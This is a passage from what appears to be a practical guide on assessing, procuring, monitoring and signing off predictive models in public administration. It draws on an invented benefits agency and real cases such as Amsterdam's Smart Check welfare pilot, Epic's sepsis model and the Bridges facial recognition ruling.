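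Differences between groups take much longer to measure. The smaller pilot would produce about 160 wrong flags, perhaps 38 of them for people born abroad. A measured ratio of 1.25 would have an interval from about 0.9 to 1.8, which includes both equality and the gap the agency set out to fix. Even a full year of flags would narrow the interval only to 1.15 to 1.35.

The agency has to decide before the pilot what it will do if the results are unclear. A small pilot is unlikely to prove discrimination, so requiring that proof before stopping would allow almost any model to continue. Requiring proof that there is no discrimination would stop every model, because a small pilot cannot provide it. The agency will continue if the pilot confirms precision and the measured ratio is below 1.5, and will then monitor the ratio every quarter.

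### Amsterdam's Smart Check

There is little good evidence on how such models behave in use. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency, notes that few independent evaluations of deployed public systems exist. Amsterdam's Smart Check is an exception because the city gave journalists its code and several versions of the model, and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

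When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether to send the application to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to a city adviser's figures reported in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). In 2019 the city began designing a model to choose which applications to investigate, in place of the caseworker. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt rather than catching as many fraudsters as possible.

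The city set its goals beforehand. It wanted to investigate fewer applicants, find problems in a higher share of those it investigated, avoid bias against vulnerable groups and outperform the caseworkers. It projected that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The developers trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, using 15 inputs that excluded gender, nationality and age.

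The city also had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures for the first version of the model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, out of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
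| Wrongly flagged, out of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model treated Dutch applicants worse by the second measure and non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three. Anyone who picked the measure after seeing these figures could have reported bias against either group. The city chose the third measure, wrong flags as a share of everyone in the group, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Officials can calculate this share without knowing which unflagged applications were in order, which they would need to know to calculate the fourth measure, the false positive rate.

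In 2022 the city tested the model on about eleven months of applications, and investigators rechecked the flagged ones with no consequences for the applicants. By the city's measure, wrongful flags were 30% more likely for people without Dutch citizenship, almost twice as likely for people with a non-Western nationality, and 14% more likely for men. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few public bodies do, and found that they showed the opposite bias, against women and Dutch nationals.

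The developers corrected the model by reweighting its training data. Among past applications that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to those from people with a non-Western nationality and more to those from people with a Western one. They did the reverse among applications that had been in order. Afterwards the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of both groups, and in internal tests it was 20% more accurate than the caseworkers. But the two groups differed more than before in the share of their flags that were wrong. The gap between full-time parents and other applicants also grew, and the city hadn't tested for that difference.

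In March 2022, the Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, advised the city to stop, arguing that scoring every applicant was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some inputs in response but continued. In *Researchworthiness*, its entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city promised that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process "on almost all sensitive characteristics" and selected applications better than staff.

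The pilot ran for a few months in 2023 and covered nearly 1,600 real applications. The model flagged more people than the old process and was barely better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged.

Lighthouse Reports considers the excess of flags easier to explain than the reversal of the bias. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The model's scores were therefore poorly calibrated, and its threshold of 0.56 was too low. A higher threshold would have fixed the excess of flags.

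The city's own account is milder. According to its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the final evaluation found that the model appeared to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The accounts of performance contradict each other and may rest on different comparisons. Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old process during the pilot, which would have ruled out a direct comparison, but the Pulitzer Center reports that a person reviewed the same applications.

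The accounts of bias are easier to reconcile. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, a rate close to the first version's. The interval for the 22% gap would then range from women being 2% less likely than men to be wrongly flagged to 52% more likely. A higher rate of wrong flags would make the interval narrower. A pilot of this size can easily produce a worrying figure without enough data to tell whether it is due to chance.

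In November 2023 the alderman for social affairs, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot because the city couldn't be sure it would prevent unintended discrimination. The city council agreed in April 2024. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, accepted that the city couldn't rule out discrimination but wanted about twelve more months to test and refine the model. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought more testing wouldn't address the main problems. In his view, correcting for nationality doesn't protect migrant women, for example, or migrant women in certain postcodes, and the city hadn't shown that the model was useful enough to justify the risk. He would prefer a model that identifies people who are entitled to welfare but don't apply.

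Loek Berkers, one of the data scientists, criticised the decision because the city went back to caseworkers whom its own analysis had found to be biased. He called this "a bit like no decision". Jiahao Chen, an ethics consultant, asked why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than people do.

Going by the journalists' figures, stopping was right even without the bias, because the model had failed at the two things meant to justify it. But no model could have met the city's condition on discrimination, since 1,600 applications can't provide certainty. A numerical limit would have given de Koning a target and de Zwart something specific to dispute. Berkers's complaint is also fair. The caseworkers returned to work without having to meet any limit, and the city has repeatedly postponed its promised report on human bias.

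### Two stop conditions for the agency

A stop condition needs five parts: what the agency measures, over what period, what value triggers the stop, who acts, and what replaces the model. "We will suspend the model if serious concerns arise" has none of them. The agency writes out all five parts of the stop conditions for precision and for the gap between groups.

| | Precision | Gap between groups |
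|---|---|---|
| Measure | Share of reviewed flags with an overpayment, without findings that a second reader or an appeal has overturned | False positive rate of claimants born abroad, divided by that of everyone else |
| Value | Below 15% | Above 1.5 |
| Period | Any two consecutive months, about 670 flags | Any quarter, about 1,000 flags |
| Who acts | The monitoring analyst reports within two working days; the responsible owner, or the deputy, suspends the model the next day | The same |
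| Replacement | Team leaders choose claims with the checklist | Random selection, until the checklist has passed the same test |

The measure of precision leaves out overturned findings because reviewers could otherwise keep the model running by recording debts that don't exist.

The periods are a compromise between acting quickly and avoiding false alarms. If the true precision is 20%, the chance that precision measured over two months of reviews falls below 15% is less than one in a thousand. If overpayments became half as common and precision fell to 11%, as in the agency's earlier calculation, the stop condition would almost certainly be met. Stopping would then reflect a good outcome, because the agency would have fewer overpayments to find.

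The quarterly trigger for the gap is a ratio of 1.5, above the full-year limit of 1.25, because quarterly figures fluctuate. If the true ratio were 1.25, a quarterly figure would exceed 1.5 about 1% of the time, compared with about 95% of the time at the original ratio of 1.69.

The replacements differ because of what happened in Amsterdam. Nobody has checked whether team leaders with a checklist send people born abroad to review even more often than the model does, so the agency can't yet offer the checklist as a remedy for unequal treatment. It therefore accepts random selection, even though this will find far fewer overpayments.

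A suspension also has to cover the claims the model has already flagged. Reviewers finish the files they have opened, and the agency removes the rest from the queue without contacting the claimants. The owner can't switch the model back on just because the figures improve, since a suspension reopens the record. Before launch, the IT department rehearses a suspension on an ordinary working day and discovers that the nightly job keeps adding flags for two days after someone turns the model off.

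## Getting the facts from a supplier

The invented agency's IT department found the fault in the nightly job in a one-day rehearsal. Other faults are harder for the agency to find because it bought its model. The supplier trained the model on the agency's past reviews, using software it also sells to other agencies. The supplier knows how it cleaned the data, which tests went badly and what has gone wrong for other customers. The agency is accountable for the model's effects on claimants, but it won't learn these facts unless the supplier shares them.

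### What to ask before signing

EU law guarantees the buyer of a high-risk system little more than the instructions for use, so the agency has to get everything else through the contract. It has the most bargaining power before it signs. It sends the supplier one request for each part of the record that depends on the supplier, and the answers become part 7.

| Part of the record | Request | Supplier's answer |
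|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Instructions for use and all sales material | Both describe choosing files for review |
| Target variable | Which outcome the model learned, and which cases the supplier left out | Overpayments that reviewers found; old claims without wage data left out |
| Assumptions log | Populations and periods tested, here and at other customers | Two other agencies, neither with self-employed claimants |
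| Risk level | Results for each group, with the number of people behind each figure | By sex and age only |
| Limits and stop conditions | Known failures, and how the software handles missing data | Fills in missing wages with the average; refuses to describe failures elsewhere |
| Sign-off | Notice of updates, and a right to refuse or reverse them | 30 days' notice; no right to reverse |

The agency notes beside each unanswered question whether the supplier refused to answer or doesn't know. A supplier that has never compared claimants by country of birth can still do so. In this case the agency had already made that comparison itself and found a serious disparity that results by sex and age would not have shown.

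A public body can easily forget to ask the supplier for group sizes, but a recall of 40% for claimants over 60 means little if it is based on only five overpayments.

Suppliers tend to be most reluctant to discuss failures, so it may work better to ask a narrow question, such as whether any customer has suspended the product and why. The agency can also phone the supplier's other customers.

### A supplier's figure and a hospital's

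A supplier can answer honestly and still give a figure that doesn't hold for the buyer. Epic Systems, whose software stores patient records for many American hospitals, supplied a model that scored patients' risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hospitals used it widely before outsiders had published much about its performance.

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine in 2018 and 2019. They measured the area under the curve, the chance that the model scores a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, and the researchers found 0.63.

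At a threshold within the recommended range, Epic's sepsis model flagged 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of 2,552 sepsis cases, a recall of 33%. Its precision was 12%, meaning that about one in eight flagged stays involved sepsis. Epic objected that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do before using the model. That is a reasonable criticism of the study, but it also means that a hospital couldn't use Epic's own figure to judge how well the model would work there.

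Part of the problem was that the model's inputs included doctors' orders for antibiotics, so the score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) found that the model did about as well as chance when they counted only scores from before doctors had recognised the illness.

These results are for an old version of Epic's model. In October 2022 the health news outlet STAT reported that Epic had changed how the model defined sepsis, made it less dependent on antibiotic orders, and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. From January 2025, American rules required suppliers of certified health-record software to give users details of a predictive model's training data and validation. In December 2025 the government proposed dropping that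 requirement.

### Testing a closed model

A buyer can test a model without seeing inside it. M-25-21, the White House memorandum on federal use of AI, requires an American agency without access to the code, model or data to test a high-impact system in some other way before launch. The memorandum's examples are sending queries to the system and observing the outputs, or giving the supplier evaluation data and getting the results back.

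The weakness of the second method is that a supplier that holds the test data can train on it. The companion memorandum on buying AI, M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), is stricter. It tells agencies to keep the data for independent evaluations out of the supplier's reach and to make it as similar as possible to the data in real use. An agency can largely satisfy both memoranda by sending the claims without the reviewers' findings and using each batch only once. Running the supplier's software on the agency's own network is better still.

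The invented agency tests the model in five steps:

1. It writes down the exact version under test.
2. It runs randomly chosen claims through the model, keeps the reviewers' findings to itself, and calculates recall, precision and the false positive rate for each group.
3. It copies 200 claims, changes one field at a time and compares the scores. If a claimant with four addresses scores much higher than the same claimant with one, the agency has found an input that needs a justification.
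4. It deletes fields to see how the software treats missing data.
5. It stores 200 claims with their scores and runs them again every month. If the scores change although the supplier has reported no update, somebody has to explain why.

The agency can't keep using its original sample of 1,000 claims for the second step, because the developers have already used it to improve the model. The agency gets new cases from the 25 random reviews it pays for each month, but they accumulate slowly.

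Outside tests are poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one claim in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 claims has a 37% chance (0.999 to the power of 1,000) of containing no affected claims. Outside tests also can't show where the training labels came from or which cases the supplier discarded, so the agency still needs the supplier's answers.

### Three sets of terms

A public buyer doesn't have to write all its requests from scratch.

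| | EU model clauses | M-25-22 | GovAI FactSheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current version | February 2025, published in March | April 2025, for tenders issued from 30 September 2025 | Template used with the 2025 handbook |
| Force | Voluntary | Binding on most US federal agencies | Voluntary, unless an agency adopts it |
| Form | Clauses to attach to a contract | Instructions to the buyer | Questionnaire for the supplier |

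The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) is a working document and not an official position. A light version covers other systems. Cooley's *Model Contractual Clauses for AI Procurement in the EU* describes annexes on the system's use, data governance and compliance measures. According to the official commentary, quoted in Oregon State Bar's *A Resource Map*, the clauses should serve until the AI Act fully applies. Because the EU has delayed the high-risk rules to December 2027, buyers will need the clauses for longer than the drafters expected. The clauses also predate the July 2026 amendments to the Act, so a buyer has to check their references to it.

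In *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, the procurement lawyer Albert Sanchez-Graells calls the 2025 update to the clauses minor and complains that the commentary gives little help in fitting them into a complete contract. If an agency attaches the clauses with the annexes half empty, the contract will look thorough but oblige the supplier to do very little.

M-25-22 is strongest on testing. Agencies must test proposed systems before choosing one, as far as practicable, and require suppliers to provide enough information to complete the impact assessment. Contracts must describe how the supplier tests the system and give the agency regular opportunities to evaluate it. The memorandum is weaker on updates, where it only encourages agencies to require suppliers to restore the old version if a new one doesn't meet performance standards. It also asks agencies to consider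 requiring notice of new AI features.

The GovAI Coalition, a network of mostly American local governments, offers the simplest of the three. Its *AI Governance Handbook* has suppliers complete the FactSheet while they are competing for the contract, so the agency can compare their answers. A new version of a product can trigger another review. The agency publishes the completed form, which is good for citizens but gives suppliers a reason to describe weaknesses vaguely.

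The invented agency asks all bidders to complete a fact sheet, with a confidential annex for failures. It takes its testing terms from M-25-22 and attaches the winner's answers to the EU clauses, so the supplier has broken the contract if any of them is false.

### When the buyer becomes the provider

The agency's developers reduced the gap between groups by dropping the address input and retraining the model. Nobody had asked whether this could change the agency's legal role. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, which reproduces the law as amended in July 2026, gives three ways in which a buyer becomes the provider of a high-risk system:

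- It puts its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract can assign the resulting duties differently.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system, including a general-purpose one, so that the system becomes high-risk.

The second, substantial modification, is the hardest to apply. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, explains that a modification is substantial if the provider didn't plan for it in the original conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) and it either affects compliance or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. In one of his examples, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level jobs, then adds attendance data and video analysis and uses it to choose employees for promotion. That change is probably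 substantial. It is less clear whether a change is substantial if the retailer only retrains the tool on recent applications or lowers the cut-off in the supplier's own settings.

Whether changing the model makes an agency its provider depends partly on what the supplier documented. The fictional agency therefore asks the supplier to include threshold changes, the removal of inputs and yearly retraining in its conformity assessment, with limits on how much performance may change. Otherwise, a change meant to treat claimants more equally could make the agency the provider.

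An agency can also take on the role of provider without buying or building anything new. Suppose reviewers paste claims into a general office assistant and ask which ten look most suspicious. The assistant's maker did not intend it for evaluating benefit claims, so the agency may have changed its purpose to a high-risk one. Schnurr considers it unclear when occasional help, such as summarising documents, amounts to such a change. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission announced separate guidance on Article 25.

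A new provider takes on the duties of risk management, technical documentation and conformity assessment. The original provider must cooperate, and under the amended article this includes, where relevant, supplying sufficient documentation, information on known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. So a buyer that becomes a provider has a clearer legal right to be told about failures than a buyer that uses the product as sold.

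The agency loses that right if the supplier has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. An agency that ignores such a ban could take on all of a provider's duties without getting any of the documents. Schnurr notes that companies supplying components for high-risk systems have a separate duty with no such exception, but that it is uncertain whether this would help. The agency would therefore be unwise to rely on that duty.

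### When the underlying model changes

The agency's current model changes only when somebody retrains it. But suppose the supplier offers a new version that uses another company's large language model to read claimants' letters and contribute to the score. That company could release an update that raises the scores slightly. If 12% of claims then passed the threshold instead of 10%, the agency would have 4,800 flagged claims a year but enough staff to review only 4,000, even though neither the agency nor its supplier had changed anything.

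An update that improves one system can still cause problems in another that relies on it. Schnurr imagines a hospital where one system rates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that rating to set its alarms on the ward. The supplier of the first system recalibrates the ratings to make them more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system now receives ratings unlike those it was tested with and may work less well.

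The AI Act barely addresses who must notify whom of version changes. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that the buyer may not have a contract with the language model's maker, because many companies reach these models through a cloud service. The agency's contract therefore requires the supplier to pass on every notice of a version change. M-25-21 has a good test for whether a change matters, which is whether it makes earlier evaluations or documentation misleading. The agency wants to apply this test itself because the supplier doesn't know everything the agency has evaluated.

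For a predictor of this kind, the record should contain:

- the exact identifier of the general-purpose model, including its date, and never a label such as "latest"
- the companies that make and host it
- the written instructions and settings that accompany each case, and the method of turning the output into a score
- the threshold and the test results for this exact combination
- the date on which the maker will withdraw the version, and what the agency will use instead.

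The Virginia Office of Data Governance and Analytics' *AI Vendor Assessment Plan* has a field for the product's version number, but that isn't enough, because a supplier can replace the language model inside a product without changing the number. The model's settings also belong in the record, because Yorke's tests of GPT-4o showed that they can change how many cases pass a threshold.

A right to return to the previous version of a model is useful only while the supplier still runs that version. After that, the agency needs another version it has already tested, or it has to use its checklist instead.

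### The trade-secret objection

Suppliers often reply that such requests would expose their trade secrets. Schnurr argues that if companies can't tell how much they will have to disclose, they may invest less or refuse to supply high-risk uses, and the public would lose useful systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared. The concern is still real, particularly for a small supplier whose main asset is its method.

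Most of the agency's requests concern how the product behaves, and a competitor can't rebuild a model from, for example, its false positive rate for people born abroad. A supplier may have good reasons to keep some details from the public, but they rarely justify keeping those details from its customer. If a request does touch on the method, the supplier can show it to the agency in confidence. Article 25 protects an original provider's trade secrets but still requires it to cooperate with a new provider. Under M-25-22, a contract may not stop officials from sharing the supplier's test methods and results within their agency, so the person who accepts the risk can read them.

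The Loomis case shows what happens when nobody insists: the judges had to write their warnings about COMPAS without knowing how it worked.

The Open Contracting Partnership's *Contract clauses* warns that unrealistic demands about transparency or accuracy can delay negotiations or make them fail. The invented agency therefore decides in advance which requests it can drop. It gives up its request for the source code, but it won't sign without results by group, permission to test, notice of version changes and some account of past failures.

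The supplier eventually lets the monitoring analyst read its list of failures under a confidentiality agreement. One entry describes an agency where flags doubled in a week because employers' wage data had stopped arriving and the software had filled in averages. The invented agency therefore lowers its limit on missing wage values from 2% to 0.5%.

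## Signing off the record and reopening it

Seven parts of the invented agency's record are complete, but nobody has yet approved the model for deployment. In part 8, a named official approves it, accepts the residual risk and records what would require the decision to be reconsidered.

### Choosing the responsible owner

The agency considers four people to sign off the record. The lead developer understands the model best but would be judging their own work. The head of IT can switch the software off but isn't responsible for overpayments or claimants' complaints. The head of reviews runs the queue but has no say over payments or appeals. The agency chooses the fourth, the director of operations, who manages the other three, has to explain bad results to the chief executive, and can send team leaders back to the checklist the same day.

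An owner should have to answer for the model's results and be able to stop the model without asking anyone. An official who doesn't answer for the results has little reason to study them, and without the power to stop the model can only report problems. The director has to meet the agency's savings target and so isn't neutral. The monitoring analyst therefore reports any breach of a stop condition to the chief executive as well as to the director.

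Four governments have made roughly similar choices, at different levels of seniority.

| Country | Who answers for the use | What that person does |
|---|---|---|
| UK | Senior responsible owner | Answers for the tool; the department publishes the owner's job title |
| Canada | Assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, or someone the head of the department names | Completes and publishes the impact assessment, and applies the safeguards it calls for |
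| United States | A trained official at the lowest appropriate level | Signs the risk acceptance |
| Australia | Accountable owner of the use case | Answers for the use within the agency; an executive signs the assessment |

The British *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard* is the most explicit about keeping the project team out of this role. The owner is usually someone other than the person who delivers the project, and ideally is responsible for the tool's daily use as well as its technical delivery.

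Canada and the United States differ most on who signs off. A Canadian assistant deputy minister ranks just below a department's top civil servant and can stop a programme, but may be responsible for a dozen systems and know them only from summaries. Vought wants quick decisions, so M-25-21 moves risk acceptance down the hierarchy. It also encourages agencies to choose officials who are accountable for what the AI is meant to achieve. An official at that level knows the work but may lack the authority to halt it. The public can't easily check this, because the inventory form in OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) records whether an independent review took place but not who accepted the risk.

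The Government of Canada has considered amendments, set out in *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), that would require the senior official to approve the assessment rather than only release a form. Before launch, the official would also approve a summary of how the use is fair, effective and transparent. An official who has to approve this summary is more likely to ask what evidence supports it.

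### A police force that trusted its supplier

A British court case shows how much an owner has to find out, even when the paperwork looks complete. South Wales Police began using live facial recognition in May 2017. Cameras on vans and poles captured the faces of passers-by, and software from the company NEC compared them with a watchlist, usually of 400 to 800 people. If a face was similar enough to one on the list, an officer compared the two pictures before anyone approached the person. The force may have scanned 500,000 faces in about 50 deployments.

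Edward Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner who said the cameras had captured him twice in Cardiff, challenged the force in court. He lost in 2019, but the Court of Appeal upheld three of his five grounds in *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020).

The force had operating procedures, a policy on sensitive data, a data protection impact assessment, and an equality impact assessment dated April 2017, the month before the first deployment. The judges rejected the complaint about the policy document and agreed that the intrusion on Bridges himself was proportionate.

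The data protection assessment was also done with some care. It explained how the system worked, acknowledged that the right to privacy was relevant, and said openly that the force intended to process as many people as possible. It concluded that the use would respect that right, but the judges found that it did not, because the rules left officers too much choice about whom to put on a watchlist and where to set up the cameras. The assessment had therefore misjudged the risks to people's rights and proposed no measures against those created by this discretion. The invented agency tests its own legal authority first partly because a mistaken legal premise can make an otherwise thorough assessment inadequate.

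The equality inquiry failed for a different reason. British public bodies must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination, both before they adopt a policy and while it is in force. Facial recognition software can misidentify women and people from ethnic minorities more often than others. The Court of Appeal agreed with Bridges that the force had never found out whether NEC's software did this, although he had not claimed that it did.

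The force pointed to the officers who checked every match. The judges replied that people also misidentify faces, and that a public body can't learn from a human check whether its software is biased. The force also relied on a review of 290 alerts by one of its constables, Dominic Edgell, who saw no sign of bias. Of the 188 alerts for men, 66% were false, compared with 82% of the 102 for women, although two women with unusually generic faces accounted for many of the false alerts for women. Nearly everyone involved was white.

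In the terms used for the benefits model, Edgell could calculate each group's precision but not its false positive rate. Calculating that rate would have required the sex and ethnicity of everyone who walked past without triggering an alert, but the software deleted their data immediately to protect their privacy.

The force obtained a statement from a manager at its supplier only because Bridges sued. The manager assured the court that the training data contained roughly equal numbers of male and female faces and a wide range of ethnicities, but the exact composition was a commercial secret. Bridges's expert, the computer scientist Anil Jain, replied that nobody could rule out bias from such a general description. The judges didn't decide who was right. They accepted that the secrecy might be understandable, but held that it prevented the force from discharging a duty it could not delegate.

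A supplier's assurance can therefore prompt an owner to investigate further, but it can't replace the owner's own checks. The judges required only reasonable steps, and such steps were available here. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, published tests of NEC's software for the police in South Wales and London. At low thresholds, false matches disproportionately affected Black people, while at higher thresholds the laboratory found no statistically significant difference. A force that knew this could set its threshold accordingly.

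The invented agency took such a step when it made its own comparison of claimants by country of birth. The judgment also means that the director must sign before the pilot. The lower court had treated the pilot phase as a reason for patience, but the Court of Appeal thought it all the more important to gather information before or during a pilot.

### An independent reader

Before anyone accepts the risk, a colleague from outside the project reads the record, as M-25-21 also requires. Under the memo, the reviewer should identify concerns and gaps in the impact assessment. The comments become part of the assessment, and the person accepting the risk must have them when deciding.

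Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* that the Biden administration's version asked for an evaluation by the agency's chief AI officer or an advisory board. Letting any uninvolved colleague do the evaluation makes reviewers easier to find, but the reviewer may have the same boss as the developers. The invented agency allows three weeks for the evaluation and assigns it to a statistician from its research department, who reports to the chief executive.

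The statistician starts with the agency's completed test of whether a flag influences reviewers. All 80 files in the test were in order. Reviewers who believed the model had flagged a file recorded a debt in 3 files, and those who believed someone had picked it at random recorded one in 2. The flag had no visible effect, although the test could have missed a slight one.

Three wrong findings in 80 is almost 4%. At that rate, 3,200 needless reviews a year would lead to about 120 people being told they owe money they don't owe. The estimate rests on three files, so the real number could plausibly be anywhere from 25 to 340. The director has to decide whether to lower the residual risk to medium. The head of reviews wants to lower it and considers such mistakes rare. The statistician doesn't think 120 false debts a year among people living on benefits can count as minor.

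### What the director signs

A signature under "the risks are acceptable" would give a later reader nothing to check. The sign-off should state which evidence the owner has seen, what the independent reviewer said and how the owner responded, who disagreed, which risk the owner accepts and why, the conditions, the review date and the date on which the approval ends. The agency's version fits on a page:

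> I approve a pilot of 500 flagged claims, starting on 1 February. Full use needs my second signature, on the results of the pilot.
>
> I have read parts 1 to 7, the results from the random sample, the 160 test readings and the supplier's list of failures. I also spent a morning with two reviewers.
>
> In a full year, I expect about 3,200 people with correct claims to go through a review. We may wrongly tell about 120 of them that they owe us money, and the number could be as low as 25 or as high as 340. We will miss about 1,200 overpayments. I accept this because payments continue during a review, we collect nothing during an appeal, and the checklist would find about 320 fewer overpayments with the same number of reviews.
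>
> The independent reviewer asked for a second reading of every recorded debt in the first three months. I agree. The reviewer also advised waiting until we know whether the model beats the points score. I disagree, because we can only find out by running the model.
>
> The head of reviews rates the residual risk as medium. I am leaving it at high until we have the second readings. We have not tested how the model treats disabled claimants, and I want those results before I sign for full use.
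>
> I will suspend the model if any stop condition in part 6 is met. I will review this decision on 1 August. It expires on 31 January, and nobody may use the model after that without a new signature.
>
> Director of operations, 12 January

The sentence about the 120 people is the most valuable one here, because if the second readings turn up 30 false debts a month, the director can't say that this was the plan. Recording the disagreements also lets a later owner see which objections the director heard and why they didn't change the decision.

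The second signature resembles a proposal in *Beyond the Questionnaire* (Chakraborty, 2026) for when a British project team hands a system over to the staff who will run it. In the first weeks of live use, the team would record a baseline that both teams could compare later months with, including the mix of incoming cases, the main performance figures and the levels that should raise an alert. The proposal is untested, but it would take little work. During the pilot, the agency notes the number of flags per week, the share of missing wage data and which staff open the review queue.

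### Waivers

An American agency needs a waiver to skip any practice that M-25-21 requires for a high-impact system, such as the independent review. Only the agency's chief AI officer can grant one, in coordination with other relevant officials, and the officer may not delegate the decision. The officer must assess the system's risks in its particular setting and find in writing that following the practice would either increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or be "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". A temporary shortage of reviewers should not normally be enough to justify a waiver.

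The chief AI officer certifies each year that the waiver is still valid, reassesses it if the circumstances change significantly, and can revoke it at any time. The agency reports each grant or revocation, with its justification, to OMB within 30 days. It had to publish a summary of every active waiver by 3 April 2026. If the agency keeps the system out of the public inventory, it must still publish how many uses have waivers and how many requirements it has waived for each.

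Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office, includes a sample waiver request in *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (Kupor, 2026), the memo with the narrow reading of "principal basis". The sample names the practice to be waived, gives the reason, lists the controls that remain, and says how long the waiver should last. A system that isn't high-impact doesn't need a waiver, and Kupor tells agencies not to combine a waiver request with a finding that the system isn't high-impact. The Department of Energy seems to have mixed up the two. When FedScoop looked for waivers in April, one of the few in use concerned a tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory that searches documents for lessons learned. The department listed the tool as not high-impact, yet reported waiving its independent review.

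Agencies handle waivers differently. The National Archives will grant them only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's shared purchasing, also sends requests to a board of senior leaders, and the Department of Labor doesn't expect to grant any. The Biden administration's 2024 memorandum allowed waivers on the same two grounds as the current standard, which weakens Langevin's claim that the current standard is more permissive. Her stronger point is that agencies with very different resources now run the process in their own ways.

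The Department of Homeland Security has gone furthest in allowing waivers. Its new policy lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement of the department's directive, including its bans on certain uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). M-25-21's rules on annual certification and publication apply to waivers of its own minimum practices and don't clearly cover a waiver of one of the department's bans, so one official may be able to lift a ban without telling the public.

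In the invented agency, the director can ask to skip a safeguard, but only the chief executive can approve the request. Otherwise the person with the savings target could remove safeguards that make it harder to meet.

### When the signature lapses

A sign-off covers a particular model, used in a particular way, based on the evidence available that day. It stops applying after what M-25-21 calls a "significant modification". The agency tests supplier updates by asking whether a change makes earlier evaluations misleading. That test comes from M-25-21's definition, which also covers changes in the conditions of use, even if the software stays the same. For example, if the agency started suspending payments during reviews, the same flag would do far more harm, and the director's reasons for accepting the risk would no longer be true.

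Canada requires the responsible official to update the assessment on a schedule and when the system's functionality or scope changes. The EU requires an update to a rights assessment when any of its six elements changes or goes out of date. Kupor adds a useful trigger to the model text for American agencies, under which they revisit their decision if an audit shows that the human checks don't work as documented.

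None of this tells staff what to do with the model while somebody reconsiders. The invented agency decides that in advance.

| Event | What happens to the model |
|---|---|
| The approval expires | Off until the owner signs again |
| The agency loses its legal authority | Off |
| The supplier releases a new version | The old version stays in use until the new one passes the tests; if the supplier withdraws it first, off |
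| Somebody proposes a new use | The approved use continues; the new one waits for an assessment |
| An assumption in the log fails | The owner decides within ten working days, unless a stop condition requires suspension |
| The owner leaves the post | The deputy takes over; off if no new owner has signed within a month |

The last row is easy to overlook. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, interviewed seven people involved in a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance and learned that three successive teams had worked on it. One of the tool's users found it hard to answer questions about much earlier stages. A new owner therefore depends on the written reasons. Having to sign also gives the new owner a natural opportunity to refuse.

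The agency uses an expiry date as well as a review date so that the model stops if staff are too busy to review it. With only a review date, it would keep running. A useful model might stop because somebody was on holiday, so the analyst sends a reminder three months ahead, and the checklist remains available.

### How use widens without a decision

Gradual changes are harder to catch because there is no obvious day to reopen the record. South Wales Police used its cameras around the 2017 Champions League final, and then on a Cardiff shopping street four days before Christmas that year. One of the watchlists for that day contained 536 people, in effect everyone suspected of a crime in the force's area. The following March, the cameras covered the entrance to a defence exhibition, with a watchlist that included people arrested at the same event the year before. Other watchlists could include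 people who were only of possible interest for intelligence purposes.

The Court of Appeal notes that the force never replaced its equality assessment of April 2017. The rules allowed officers to move from a football final to Christmas shoppers and a site of protest. A narrower statement of intended use would have forced someone to ask whether the assessment still covered each new use.

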